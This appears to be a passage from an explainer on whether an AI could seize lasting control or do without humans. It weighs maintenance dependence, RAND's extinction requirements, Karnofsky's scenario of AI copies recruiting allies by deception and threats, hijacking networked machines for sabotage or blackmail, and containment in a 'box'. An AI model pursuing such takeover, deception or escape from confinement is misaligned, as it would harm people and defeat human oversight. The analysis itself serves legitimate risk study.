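An AI that advised a president or a general could have that kind of conversation every day. It would have to compete for influence, since powerful people have other advisers, and many of them are suspicious of anyone who seems to be gaining influence. It would also be limited by what the leader could get others to do, since officers and officials, like a company's employees, may resist orders outside the leader's accepted role. The AI could use the leader's power most easily for things that subordinates would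 believe the leader wanted.

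## From influence to control

An AI that hired and persuaded people could do a lot of damage, but it would still need people to repair power lines, replace failed servers and make new chips. If it killed those people, or caused so much chaos that they stayed at home, it would soon stop running. This dependence is probably the best reason to doubt that an AI without a body could take lasting control and do without people.

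The journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in Understanding AI that a rogue AI would start without the manpower, infrastructure and natural resources needed to control the world. When he wrote, few if any robots could fix overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers.

In 2026, Lee debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* with Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. They disagree much more about the future than about the present. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee accepts this.

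Lee thinks the number is large partly because the work is spread out. A machine might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody has to be at that mine for the other 1%. People also know things that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the factories, and an AI that had lost those workers might have the same trouble.

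Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable. A generally capable AI could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. This is plausible for a chip factory, but an AI would rely on thousands of suppliers, and some have much less reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do that work.

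### Ruling people and doing without them

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), from the research organization RAND, examines the most extreme outcome, human extinction. The project's leader, Michael Vermeer, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to work out how an AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change. They started from the hypothesis that no scenario would make AI conclusively an extinction threat.

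They concluded that even detonating all of the world's 12,000-plus nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. Diseases and extremely powerful greenhouse gases were more plausible threats, though both would be very hard to use to kill everyone. According to The Sociable, the report says extinction would not be plausible in any of the three scenarios unless somebody intended it.

The team also concluded that an AI would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

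- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing for long enough.
- It would have to keep going without people, since it would still have work to do after society began to collapse.

The last requirement, which is maintenance dependence again, applies to an AI that wants to kill everyone, but one that wanted to rule people might not have to meet it. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a separate milestone for independence, which is a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world before reaching that milestone, and keep firm control while people still did key physical work.

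Human rulers have always depended on the people who feed and arm them, yet some have ruled for decades. An electrician at a data center already keeps AI systems running in return for wages, without any AI having to persuade them. An AI that depends on people for maintenance could not kill its workers or wreck the economy that supplies them without endangering itself, but it might still be able to give them orders. Its dependence does give people some power over it, though only if enough of them know what is happening and stop work together.

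### Several hundred million copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky discusses how AIs without bodies could be dangerous. By "defeat" he means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all people. He assumes that AIs coordinate to attempt this and leaves aside why they would want to.

Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do roughly what a human can do when working remotely from a computer. He doesn't assume superintelligence, and the AI's strength comes from the number of copies. Using estimates based on an earlier report by Cotra, he supposes that training the AI takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could also run 300 million copies for a year each, equal to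 about 6% of the world's 5 billion working-age people.

These copies earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. They recruit human allies by deception, threats or genuine promises of good treatment later. The allies rent servers and buy property, so everything officially belongs to humans. The AIs then have a headquarters where they can build robots and develop weapons. Eventually governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

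Karnofsky compares this to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilization using only the internet. People would be right to worry about them, so the comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks harm requires a body. But it leaves out the AIs' main weakness, which is that they would run in data centers on Earth that their enemies maintain. The people on the other planet presumably have their own food and electricity.

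Lee did not accept that the AIs could develop enough military equipment to overpower civilization. In a reply to a reader of Understanding AI, he grants the AI a trillion dollars and the virtual labor of a million workers, but still sees obstacles. A large factory usually needs a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers would realize that they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. A remote island would have no port or airport, and the US government would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make plenty of small arms, but not the heavy equipment needed to win a global war. Lee admits that a superintelligent AI might think of something he can't.

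This objection is strong if an AI has to build an army from nothing. In the future Karnofsky considers most likely, however, people have already put AIs to work throughout the economy, perhaps including large numbers of robots and military drones. The AIs would not have to build an army in secret, because people would already have built one. They would also have bodies, so this scenario is as much about what people hand over to AIs as about what an AI could do with an internet connection.

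Karnofsky also considers a world in which people create very few AIs. One of them breaks into some servers, copies itself and recruits a few people, who appear to be renting computers for a trading business. The AI could gain money and many more copies this way, but it would still face Lee's problem with the permits and the workers.

### Directed by earpiece

An AI might stop needing human expertise long before it stops needing human physical labor. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note published by Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to direct human workers first and replace them with robots later. The workers would wear cameras and microphones so that the AI could watch and advise each of them as they worked.

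Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could increase physical output about tenfold. Individual workers would produce about twice as much, better-run organizations would produce about three times as much, and people leaving office jobs would roughly double the number of manual workers. These factors multiply to 12, which they round down to 10. Even 10 may be too high, because good workers are part of what makes an organization productive, so multiplying the factors probably counts some gains twice.

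Directed labor would also weaken the workers' position. An engineer who knows how to fix a chip-making machine is hard to replace, but an AI that has this knowledge may need only someone with working hands and an earpiece. Lee thinks such a society could in theory exist a decade or more before robots can do everything humans can. He hopes the workers would not put up with it.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people the AI would still need. Cotra suggests that a few thousand could be enough if millions of robots did everything else. Lee thinks an AI running a society through earpieces would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the remaining jobs would be scattered across the world. At $50,000 a year each, 1,000 workers would cost $50 million a year and 10 million would cost $500 billion. Cotra points out that once the AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small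 group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

### Robots in 2026

An AI may depend on people for maintenance only temporarily, because people will probably build the robots it needs. Robots are useful, and companies are already trying to build them. But the AI would still need bodies, and people have some time to decide what those bodies should be able to do.

Cotra believes manufacturers are producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but says they are not very useful yet. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. The robot maker Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. According to Alt and colleagues, models trained on large and varied robot datasets still fail at unfamiliar tasks that involve handling objects.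 A newer model, π0.5, has worked in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, which is real progress, but repairing a broken power line would be much harder.

Cotra and Binder think robots mainly lack good enough minds. Binder points out that people have used remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s to handle radioactive material, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery, so a machine can evidently do skilled work if something competent controls it. Lee is more worried about their bodies. Robot hands have a much poorer sense of touch than human ones, and a robot whose elbow motor wears out every week is useless to most businesses.

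Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labor that costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks of working around the clock. This assumes the robot works as fast as a person and lasts those 1,000 hours without expensive repairs. The remote-controlled machines aren't evidence that it would, because people used them in places too dangerous to enter, where they could justify a high cost.

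If AI becomes able to do human work at a competitive price, the number of robots in the world could grow very quickly. Its last doubling took six years. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that self-replicating robots could double in about a year with current physical technology and plenty of AI labor. Binder estimates a similar doubling time for the output of a fully automated economy, using US government data on what 402 industries buy from each other. However, Binder expects overall production to take several years to double at first, because so few autonomous robots exist.

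Binder also argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. This is a good argument about growth, but the AI would still depend on people, because an economy that is 95% automated could halt if the people doing the other 5% stopped working. Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that removing all the humans from any major sector would still reduce its output by 100%. To survive alone, an AI would need machines that could do every essential job, including the rare and awkward ones.

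Cotra nevertheless thinks that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. They disagree partly about a route that doesn't use ordinary robots, in which a superintelligent AI directs laboratory work to create tiny machines that copy themselves. Lee suspects that this would take decades. The state of robotics is very weak evidence about this route either way, and neither of them offers evidence that would settle the question.

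### Machines already on networks

An AI that could take over machines people already use might not have to wait for new robots. RAND warns that millions of robots could one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". In another RAND scenario, AI gains control of the systems that run water and power supplies.

To use such machines, an AI would first have to break into the computers that control them, but it might not need anything as ambitious as Alexander's worldwide virus. Binder reports that days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government temporarily put export controls on it because AI models had become so good at hacking. Officials seem to have taken the danger seriously, but the controls are not evidence that the model could have taken over a power station.

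Breaking into a company's computers doesn't necessarily give an intruder control of anything physical, because many computers only hold information. Where a network does connect to machinery, the machines can do only what their builders designed them to do, and staff on site may be able to disconnect them or run them by hand. An intruder could quickly cause serious harm by stopping equipment that people rely on. Using that equipment to build an industrial base would take months or years, during which somebody would have to deliver materials and fix whatever broke. Stolen access is therefore much more useful for sabotage or blackmail than for replacing human workers.

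### Between the cave and the open internet

Developers could try to prevent all this by cutting the AI off from the world. In the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander imagines a superintelligence in an airtight chamber deep in a cave, with no internet connection and only trained security experts to talk to. He calls it "possibly safe but definitely useless", because building it gains nothing unless people use its answers. If the experts ask it for a cancer cure and it names a chemical, they have to decide whether to inject that chemical into millions of people.

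The same reply appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, the AI is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice, who follows its instructions for building a technology that no human fully understands. The AI is then acting on the world through Alice, even if it never manipulates her into letting it out.

This works well against total isolation, but there are many arrangements between that and free access to the internet. An AI could answer questions without being able to send messages. It could have a few tools, a small budget and a person who must approve every payment. Some answers are also much easier to check than others. A simple program can verify a mathematical proof line by line without trusting whoever wrote it, so an AI that produced only such proofs would be useful and give Alice very little to do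 in the physical world.

A new drug is harder to check. Doctors can test it on a small group before they give it to millions, but a trial might miss a harm that takes ten years to appear. The website argues that checking a superintelligence's invention would be like trying to understand a machine from an advanced alien race that wanted to trick you. That may be right for the most ambitious inventions, but developers could still refuse to build those and use the AI for things they can check, a partial confinement that would give up some of the benefit to avoid some of the danger.

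Containment also has to work everywhere. Alexander imagines that the first twenty teams keep their superintelligences in caves and the twenty-first is less careful. The main complaint on the website is that developers have barely tried to contain AI. They connect it to the internet, let it run code and give it access to people's email, because a connected AI makes more money.

### The pace of institutions

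In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and expect its largest economic and social effects to take decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the later work of building useful products and getting people to adopt them. They argue that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's capabilities.

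This is compatible with Alexander's four premises about intermediaries, money and words. It contradicts a further premise the argument needs to reach lasting control, that physical power will follow soon after capability. Lee gives an example of how slowly this can happen. Six years before his debate with Cotra, he visited a university where small delivery robots were bringing people lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee doesn't think they needed any major technical breakthrough.

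Cotra doubts that rules, culture or physical bottlenecks would hold back the AI industry itself by more than a couple of years, since AI companies are already automating their own work as fast as they can. Binder thinks slow adoption would only delay an automated economy. Even if both are right about data centers, they could be wrong about mines and power lines, whose owners are not AI companies and have more reason to be cautious.

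Slow institutions offer little protection against blackmail or sabotage, because an AI acting in secret would not wait for their approval. Their slowness is better protection against an AI that wants to do without people, because the AI could take over only the robots and factories that somebody had already built. People could also deliberately keep AI dependent on them. One reader of Understanding AI suggested banning robots dexterous enough to maintain computers and other robots, and accepted that the economic cost would be huge. The ban would have to hold in every country, but Binder expects that any country that allowed the robots would be vastly richer within a few years.
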